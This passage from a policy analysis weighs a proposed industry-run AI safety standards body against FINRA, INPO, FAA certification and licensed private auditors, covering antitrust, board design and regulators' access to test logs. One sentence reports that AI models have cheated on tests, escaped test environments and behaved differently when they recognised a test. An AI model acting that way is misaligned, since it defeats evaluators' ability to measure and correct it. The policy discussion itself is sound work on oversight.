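The reports don't explain who would pay for SAFA or appoint its board, but they name people considered for senior posts, some of whom the working group had not yet approached. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether METR qualifies as an auditor, as would Christiano in assessing OpenAI's test results.

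### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its authority comes from federal law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A broker that loses its membership generally can't continue in the business.

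The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, hears appeals against its penalties and can inspect its records. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards developed by the industry, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. In November 2024, for example, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision.

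Even with this support, FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about the Stanford group, which sold fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA did not stop the fraud, which grew to about $7 billion. The SEC had suspected the group since 1997 but sued only in 2009, so having a public regulator above a private one doesn't guarantee that either will act.

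Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA can police brokers adequately and warned that an AI version without an agency behind it would be even weaker.

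Egan and his colleagues could do their research because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. An AI standards body that published each developer's failed audits and late incident reports would let outsiders judge the body as well as the developers.

### The nuclear industry's self-regulator

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect and rate each site about every two years. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with the others, so a poor rating is embarrassing.

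The system seems to have helped. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the same plants, also became stricter. Neither organisation noticed the deep corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered it in 2002.

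In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the industry-run Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) depended on each other. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors for changes, and senior executives left.

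INPO's reports are confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak openly. The NRC may read the plant evaluations, and INPO has given it reports on accidents and near misses on condition that it keep them secret. A public-interest group sued for access to those reports, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court ruled for the agency. The court held that the government could withhold commercial information a company had volunteered if the company would not normally publish it. The ruling weakens one objection AI developers might make to sharing test logs with a federal agency, that the logs would become public, but keeping them secret would also prevent outside researchers from checking them.

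| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | The SEC supervises it | The NRC regulates the same plants | None planned at launch |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Universal, and a condition of insurance | Undecided |
| Pressure on members | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Ratings, premiums, other companies' opinion | Not set out |
| What the regulator can see | The SEC can inspect its records | NRC staff can read plant evaluations | Not set out |

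AI developers also have less reason than power companies to be frank with one another. INPO's founders mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so one plant could share a repair method without losing customers to another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a description of how one of them got a model to hack better could help the others. They do share the original motive of INPO's founders, which was to avoid a disaster that would bring strict rules for everyone.

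### The case for letting the industry start

Supporters can argue that the realistic alternative to SAFA is no common rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, counts eleven weeks without new laws from Amodei's September call for oversight to the end of November. Three companies that already run these tests could agree on a reporting format in weeks and change the tasks as soon as the tasks became too easy for their models.

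AI companies also have knowledge that a new agency would need years to acquire. Their engineers have seen models cheat, escape from test environments and behave differently when they recognise a test. A joint body could collect those cases and warn every member, much as INPO sends reports of faults at one nuclear plant to the others. A state agency with few technical staff could use methods that had worked, and Congress could later give them legal force.

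The companies' speed and expertise are a good reason to let them write first drafts of the standards, but a much weaker reason to let them judge the results, because a developer still wants to pass.

### Self-judgement, entry costs and antitrust law

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was writing about Amodei's essay, but his objection applies equally to SAFA, whose founders would set rules for themselves and their competitors.

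According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb its fixed costs while firms that make many small custom models can't. An expensive SAFA audit would raise the same problem. If an audit cost $500,000, a developer earning $500 million a year would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, and a start-up earning $1 million would spend 50%. The usual reply, according to Ya Libnan, is that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. SAFA could charge fees in proportion to revenue and require the full audit only for models that did well on a cheap screening test.

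American antitrust law generally lets competitors agree on technical standards, but an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel restricting supply. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

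His suspicion has a precedent in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a private standards association might approve plastic ones. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic pipe failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments turned the association's code into law. SAFA's founders could do something similar with less effort. For example, they could require a form of monitoring that works only on models that run on the developer's own servers, so that models customers download could never meet the standard.

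A 2004 law already limits the damages that standards organisations face if they notify the antitrust authorities and follow an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. It does not protect the companies taking part. SAFA may therefore be able to write a test method without a new exemption if it admits its members' rivals and critics. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentioned is harder to defend, and a government order to every developer would be legally safer than a private agreement among three of them.

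### Amodei's case for a federal agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He also wants limits on this power to prevent political favouritism.

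InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic believes one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is his best argument against relying on a voluntary body. A legal duty also covers developers that expect to fail the test, the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has drafted a narrower bill and privately given it to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce to report an imminent serious risk within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe, with the same thresholds for damage and casualties as California's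 SB 53. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so states would lose some of the information they now receive.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The government has already used other powers to stop models. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published new principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and InfoCom reports that he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

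Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks has mocked the idea of an AI agency as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. A more serious warning comes from the FAA, which lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about the software involved. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft but lacked the facts that would have led it to use that power.

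### Competing private bodies with a government licence

Amodei would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects. Dean Ball developed a version of this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and a developer could choose one to certify and audit it. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The commission could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

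Competition would let several test methods develop at once, and a body that found a better hacking test could adopt it without waiting for a national committee. But developers might choose the most lenient body. Credit-rating agencies were tempted to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a high rating on mortgage investments. Ball relies on the licensing commission to prevent this, but the commission could hardly identify a lenient body without seeing test results from all of them.

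The protection from lawsuits could also deprive regulators of information. If certification blocked a hospital's suit after a cyberattack, internal test results that a court could have ordered our developer to produce might never become public. California dropped a similar defence from SB 813 before passing it. A safer reward would be faster government purchasing, or a lower audit fee for developers with a good record.

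### The White House accord and Appia

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord creates no regulator, and its commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set target dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls should be in place, and an independent committee of each company's board should aim to have met to review compliance.

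These dates make the accord more concrete, but the companies may have to hire their auditors before SAFA has been set up and can decide who is qualified. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't say that the auditors will send their findings to the government. An official may therefore learn that our developer has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts projects shared by competing companies, has its own project in this area, called Appia. The foundation can't compel developers to take part or hand over test results, so regulators could at most use Appia as a source of shared methods.

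### Design choices that would make SAFA useful to a regulator

Suppose SAFA decides that a model passes its hacking test if it solves fewer than 70 of 100 tasks with one try at each. Our developer's model solves 60 and receives a certificate. A state attorney general who sees only the certificate doesn't learn that the model solved 78 when given up to 20 tries at each task, or that nobody tested it on deceptive emails. She needs a right to the raw results, including the logs and any discarded runs. SAFA could give named agencies the right to request these files through the contract that every member signs, without waiting for Congress. A later law could add penalties for refusing.

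The board would decide how strict that pass mark is. If the three founders each had a seat on a board of seven, they would need only one more vote for a majority. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and SAFA could go further by barring founders from votes on pass marks and on their own models. Outsiders on the board would still have little power if member companies could cut the budget each year, so they should commit their fees several years ahead.

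SAFA would also have to publish its methods, including the scoring rules, the number of attempts and the reasons for the pass mark, though it could keep the tasks secret. The companies may be tempted to leave this work until last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a governance framework from OpenAI covered federal preemption of state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessments.

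Expulsion from SAFA would be a weak penalty if a developer could still sell its models. INPO's example suggests a private solution, in which insurers or large customers require membership. But an insurer can drop the requirement, and a developer with enough cash can do without insurance. A government could make membership of an approved body a legal condition of releasing a frontier model, though it would then have to ensure that SAFA admitted the founders' rivals on fair terms.

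Once SAFA's standards had legal consequences, a public authority would need the power to reject them. The standards could have such consequences sooner than the founders' informal plans suggest. Illinois will require auditors to follow "best practices", and California's AB 1405 will require "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. An auditor could argue that a SAFA standard meets both descriptions. Audits under these laws could then use a privately set pass mark that no official had approved.

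The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule and can extend the process to 240, which is too slow for updating hacking tasks. Officials could instead approve the lasting parts of a standard in advance, such as the duty to report every run, and let SAFA change the tasks immediately, subject to later rejection. To judge those changes well, the officials' staff would have to run some of the tests themselves.
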